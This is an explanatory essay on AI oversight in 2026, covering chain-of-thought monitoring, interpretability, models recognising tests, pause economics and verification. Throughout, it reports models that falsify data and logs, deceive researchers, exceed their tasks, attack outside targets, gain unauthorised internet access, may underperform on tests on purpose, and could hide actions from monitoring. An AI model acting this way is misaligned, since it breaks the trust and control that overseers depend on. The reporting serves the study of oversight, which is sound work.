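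The trend is still a bad sign for an intelligence explosion, because OpenAI doesn't know what caused it and an explosion would leave researchers little time to find out. The model's ability to control its written reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, although OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't directly reward or penalise that reasoning. OpenAI says that a similar decline over the next generations would soon make it much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

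Competition could make this worse. Astra uses a looped transformer, a design that passes information through the same layers several times before the model writes anything. OpenAI doesn't think the design explains the change, but Fortune (2026) reports that safety experts fear other companies will take it further, until people can't read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wants an industry standard to prevent this. By November, OpenAI had already published a system card for a newer model, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

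### Looking inside the network

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways to audit a model besides reading its chain of thought. The most direct is interpretability, the study of the numbers inside the network while it works.

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a promising result in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They developed a tool that identifies which concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, whether or not it writes them. They call the internal patterns for these concepts the J-space. If the pattern for "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. The model also uses the J-space for the intermediate steps of silent reasoning.

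When the researchers stopped Claude from using its J-space, it could still hold a normal conversation but lost its more complex reasoning abilities. This suggests that the tool shows something the model relies on rather than just a by-product. An overseer could therefore follow some of a model's reasoning even if its chain of thought were empty.

The view is far from complete. Anthropic says that the J-space plays no part in most of what a language model does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts. A harmful habit could operate outside it, just as people act on habits without thinking about them. The tool also looks for concepts that a model could put into words, but a superhuman system might reason with concepts that have no name in any human language. An overseer might see that such a concept was active without knowing what it meant. Like the benchmarks, these tools would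 need to be retested on each new design.

### Models that recognise tests

Developers can also watch how a model behaves, but this works only if it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The table compares newer models with older ones. Its rows use different methods, so figures can't be compared across rows.

| Test | Evidence of recognition | Older model | Newer model |
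|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's simulated coding tasks | Written reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol: 2.8% | GPT-6 Astra: 9.6% |
| Apollo Research's tests for deception | Written reasoning | GPT-5.5: 27.7% | GPT-6 Astra: 41.1% |
| Anthropic's behavioural audits | Internal signals linked to a choice the model made | Claude Opus 5: 32% | Claude Mythos 5.2: 43% |

Astra's rate in Apollo's tests rose to 50.6 per cent when it could reason for as long as possible. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, also detect safety tests. OpenAI said in December 2026 that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

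A model's average rate of recognising tests can understate how much the evidence has weakened, because the model probably recognises some kinds of test more often than others. A test in which a model has a chance to take over a data centre is much harder to make realistic than one in which it fixes a bug, so a model could recognise most of the tests that matter most while its average rate remained fairly low. If it instead recognised 43 per cent of tests at random and behaved perfectly in those, developers would still see 57 per cent of its misbehaviour, which would be enough to notice any common fault.

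In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment. When the rules didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. With an explicit ban, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, so it may have attacked partly because it thought nobody could be harmed. The institute couldn't yet tell how much this mattered, and it noted that models have previously mistaken real systems for simulations.

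OpenAI tried to correct for models recognising tests by leaving out every coding task in which either model mentioned a possible test. Astra still took about 57 per cent fewer seriously misaligned actions than its predecessor. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in writing, as Anthropic's probes of Mythos Preview showed. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers realise, and could deliberately do badly on some of them.

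A better approach is to suppress or strengthen a model's internal signs of recognising an evaluation and measure how its behaviour changes. Anthropic has done this for some models, but *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that the company's report on Mythos 5.2 gives little idea of whether this recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, it is hard to know how far to trust the rest of the audit.

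### What carries over to superintelligence

None of these experiments involved a system far more capable than people. The closest thing to evidence about such a system is the idea of a chain of small steps, each like the step from Sonnet 5 to Opus 4.8. Aschenbrenner's jump to superintelligence multiplies effective compute by about 100,000, or nearly 17 doublings. If each doubling continues to add about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, the jump is about 75 points, or 37 two-point steps.

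At 60 hours a step, the search for alignment methods would take about three months, which might fit into an intelligence explosion. Reliability is the bigger problem. If each of the 37 steps had a 99 per cent chance of success and one failure ruined the chain, the whole chain would succeed 69 per cent of the time. Raising that to 96 per cent would require each step to be 99.9 per cent reliable. Later checks might catch some earlier failures, but a misaligned system could make those checks less reliable.

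No present method can show that a step is 99.9 per cent reliable. Developers would have to see it work hundreds or thousands of times on systems whose true goals they knew, and repeat this as designs changed. They can train models with known faults and test whether their methods find the faults, as OpenAI planned in 2023. But a fault they planted may be easier to find than one that arose by accident in a system they don't understand.

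Some checks work however large the gap in ability is. A simple program can verify a formal mathematical proof, no matter how capable the system that found it. A superhuman AI could therefore prove that a piece of software has no flaw of a certain kind, and people could rely on the proof. This could make computers much more secure during an intelligence explosion. Such proofs wouldn't solve alignment, because nobody knows how to write "this AI does what its users intend" as a statement that a program could check.

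## Whether a slowdown could hold

Nobody can yet show that a superhuman system is safe, so developers would need either extra time to check each new one or many more researchers working on the problem. In a race, a developer that stops while its rivals continue uses up its lead, and one that moves researchers to alignment uses it up more slowly.

### How much time a lead buys

Lead time is how long the leading developer could stop before a rival caught up. If a company is four months ahead and its rival keeps going at the same pace, the company can stop for four months before losing its lead. If it worked at half speed instead, the lead would last eight months, but the company would make four months' progress in that time, so safety researchers would still gain only four months. However the company spreads the delay, it can't gain more than that without falling behind.

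Suppose the company moves 30 per cent of its researchers to alignment instead of stopping completely. If the parallel-work exponent is 0.5, its progress slows by about 16 per cent, and a four-month lead lasts about two years. If the exponent is 1, the lead lasts about 13 months. Rivalry is therefore a smaller obstacle to moving researchers than to stopping completely.

An intelligence explosion would make the same four-month lead matter much more. Suppose the leader fully automates its research four months before its rival and then advances at ten times the old pace. When the rival automates its own research, the leader is ahead by 40 months of progress at the old pace. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* warns that a modest lead could become decisive in this way, and that even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke international conflict.

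Stopping for too long would also set the leader back further. If the leader stopped for five months as soon as it had automated its research, the rival would end up one month ahead, and a month at that pace brings ten months' worth of progress.

The leads seem to be short. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei runs one of these companies, so his estimate isn't independent. Outsiders can compare only the models they can access, so a company that withholds its best models may be further ahead than it appears.

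If he is right, one company could stop alone for a few months at most. All the American companies together could stop for 6 to 12 months before Chinese developers caught up. Amodei would like an extra year or two. That would use up the whole American lead, so it would require China's cooperation or some way of slowing Chinese developers down.

### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safety measures fell behind. It did delay the general release of its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote that this had probably cost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from December. But delaying a release doesn't pause development, because a company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one. Anthropic's own researchers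 were already using a preview of Mythos in March.

Several incidents followed that summer. In July, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that by late September, OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, though most weren't known to have caused harm.

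In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. OpenAI fixed the flaws they found, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October, so the halt lasted less than a month.

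In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model didn't follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI put it more mildly, saying the model wasn't as good as it wanted at staying within its authorisation and at telling users what work it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months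 later.

Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were following them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Amodei said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with the company's security by January. Smaller research projects continued, and he expected them to make up for some of the lost time.

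Anthropic also kept releasing products, as did its rivals. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, though it held back the general release of some newer models until it could detect misuse better. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's plan, counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November.

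### From six weeks to a year

These episodes show that a leading company can interrupt important work while its competitors continue. They also show that a short stop can be useful, since OpenAI found and fixed flaws it hadn't known about.

A year's pause would be nearly nine times as long as Anthropic's six-week delay. If a company with a three-month lead paused alone, six weeks would halve its lead and a year would put it nine months behind.

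Each company also decided for itself what to stop and when to start again. Neither had to persuade a rival to stop too or let an inspector check that it had stopped. The halts are therefore good evidence that companies can pause briefly and voluntarily, but little evidence of whether several companies would keep to a long pause that some of them wanted to end.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning Amodei announced the delay, but Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't settle whether a slowdown could hold. Some staff might support a longer stop. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, says that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think it is no longer safe to release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones.

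Companies can't easily agree to stop together, because competition law restricts deals between rivals. In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI development. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs see the slowdown as a potential harm to paying subscribers.

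*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. Even if the suit fails, it gives companies a reason to be careful about what they promise each other until the government permits them to coordinate.

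### The case against slowing down

At a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", short for "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes him calling the technology "almost completely good" and crediting it with extraordinary prosperity and growth. He also said that people had to manage its bad elements very carefully, so he objects to controls on development but not to all precautions.

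Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also doubts that the whole industry needs to slow down. At the White House in September, he emphasised several layers of audits and controls, and the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). Audits can catch faults in one system without delaying the next if the auditors can keep up, but that becomes much harder if each new system arrives within weeks.

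The most common argument against slowing down is competition with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says American companies must keep their lead because that lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which people are already using in cyberattacks. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips in November, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent thinks China's own chips are probably many years behind.

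This argument is strong against a long pause by the United States alone, since a year-long pause would use up the American lead even by the highest estimate. It is weaker against a pause of a few weeks or months. If chip restrictions work, they weaken the argument further, because a country with a growing lead can give up some of it to work on safety. But Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom VOA quotes, thinks that China is still close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any talks on cooperation.

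Other critics distrust the companies asking for rules. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's legislative plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would benefit from rules their smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow. He says the costs would be especially hard on businesses that make many small custom models. A speed limit could avoid this problem by covering only the few developers training the most capable systems.

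Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects to that version too. He argues that regulating only the leading companies would let them write the rules and keep others out, and that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. These are good reasons to limit a regulator's powers and let courts review its decisions, but they don't address the claim that an unregulated race is more dangerous.

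Some supporters of a slowdown also want to stay ahead. Amodei thinks a responsible leader can set standards that others copy, for example when job candidates tell a rival that they chose Anthropic because of a safety practice. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's racing also encourages its rivals to race. He adds that a company can set such an example from second place, as Amodei admits. If so, Anthropic would keep some of its influence even if it lost a few months of its lead.

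### What inspectors would have to check

Countries or companies that agreed to pause would want evidence that the others had stopped. Outsiders currently can't fully check even Anthropic's six-week delay. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The prospectus Anthropic filed in October is some evidence that the delay is real, because it already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there could have legal consequences.

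An international agreement would need much better evidence than this. The table shows what inspectors might use and how a developer could try to deceive them.

| What they would check | Possible evidence | How a developer could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Who has large numbers of chips | Sales records, electricity use, visits to data centres | Hide chips or rent them through another company |
| Whether anyone is training a more capable model | Records kept by the chips, saved copies of the network | Falsify the records or split the run between several sites |
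| Whether algorithms are improving too quickly | Experiment records, interviews with staff, tests of new models | Keep discoveries secret until the pause ends |

Inspectors could check a developer's declared training run without repeating all of it. If the developer saved a copy of the network at regular intervals, dividing the run into 1,000 stretches, the inspectors could pick 60 stretches at random, repeat the calculations and compare the results with the saved copies. If the developer had falsified 50 stretches, the inspectors would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one, using about 6 per cent of the computation of the full run.

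Inspectors would need the developer's code and data to run this check, and companies guard both closely. The check would also miss any training on chips the inspectors didn't know about.

Hidden chips would become more dangerous as algorithms improved. If a country hid 5 per cent of its chips and algorithms became 20 times as efficient, the hidden chips could do what its whole stock could do before the improvement. That would take about 2.7 years if efficiency tripled each year, or a little over three months at ten times that pace.

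Software research is much harder to detect than a large training run, which occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months and uses a lot of electricity. A better algorithm may be a short piece of code that researchers have tested in many small experiments. AI researchers can run these experiments on the same chips used to answer customers' questions, and an inspector who measured only electricity use couldn't tell the two jobs apart.

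Inspectors would also have to decide what counts as forbidden research. Anthropic's 14-day wait, for example, doesn't apply to alignment, security and safety research. Many experiments could both improve safety and make future models more capable, and Anthropic decides whether each one is exempt. Independent evaluators with the same access as employees could question those decisions. The United States and China seem much less likely to give each other's inspectors that kind of access.

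*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* therefore urges governments to develop verification tools before they need them. It also recommends that they clarify how deterrence would work around an intelligence explosion, so that no country escalates a conflict because it misunderstood another.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies promised to monitor models during training and use, set up internal teams to check that the monitoring works, and hire outside auditors. An independent committee of each company's board would review the audits and make sure the company fixed any problems.

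The accord is voluntary. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". The administration has also set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group adopted its charter in mid-October. The group is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies and is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February 2027.

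Officials met the companies again on 3 December and set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it would introduce the controls, all by the end of 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have their board committees meet by then.

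None of these commitments limits how fast a company develops AI. The auditors could still make a future limit easier to enforce, because they would already know the companies' systems and could check whether a promised halt had happened. To check this, they would need access to training plans and research records, as well as the safety controls the accord covers.

### The US–China dialogue

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments, though only the American one uses the term "super intelligence". The next exchange was due in November.

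Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that each country would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other, and probably assign technical staff to the work. They might, for example, report an AI agent that gained unauthorised access to websites in either country. Such reports could keep either country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but they wouldn't show whether either had slowed its research.

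The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination on safety and for keeping AI under human control, while Trump rejected global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. That agreement does not limit how quickly companies develop AI.

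Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump and Xi's disputes over AI chips and export controls also remained open. They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
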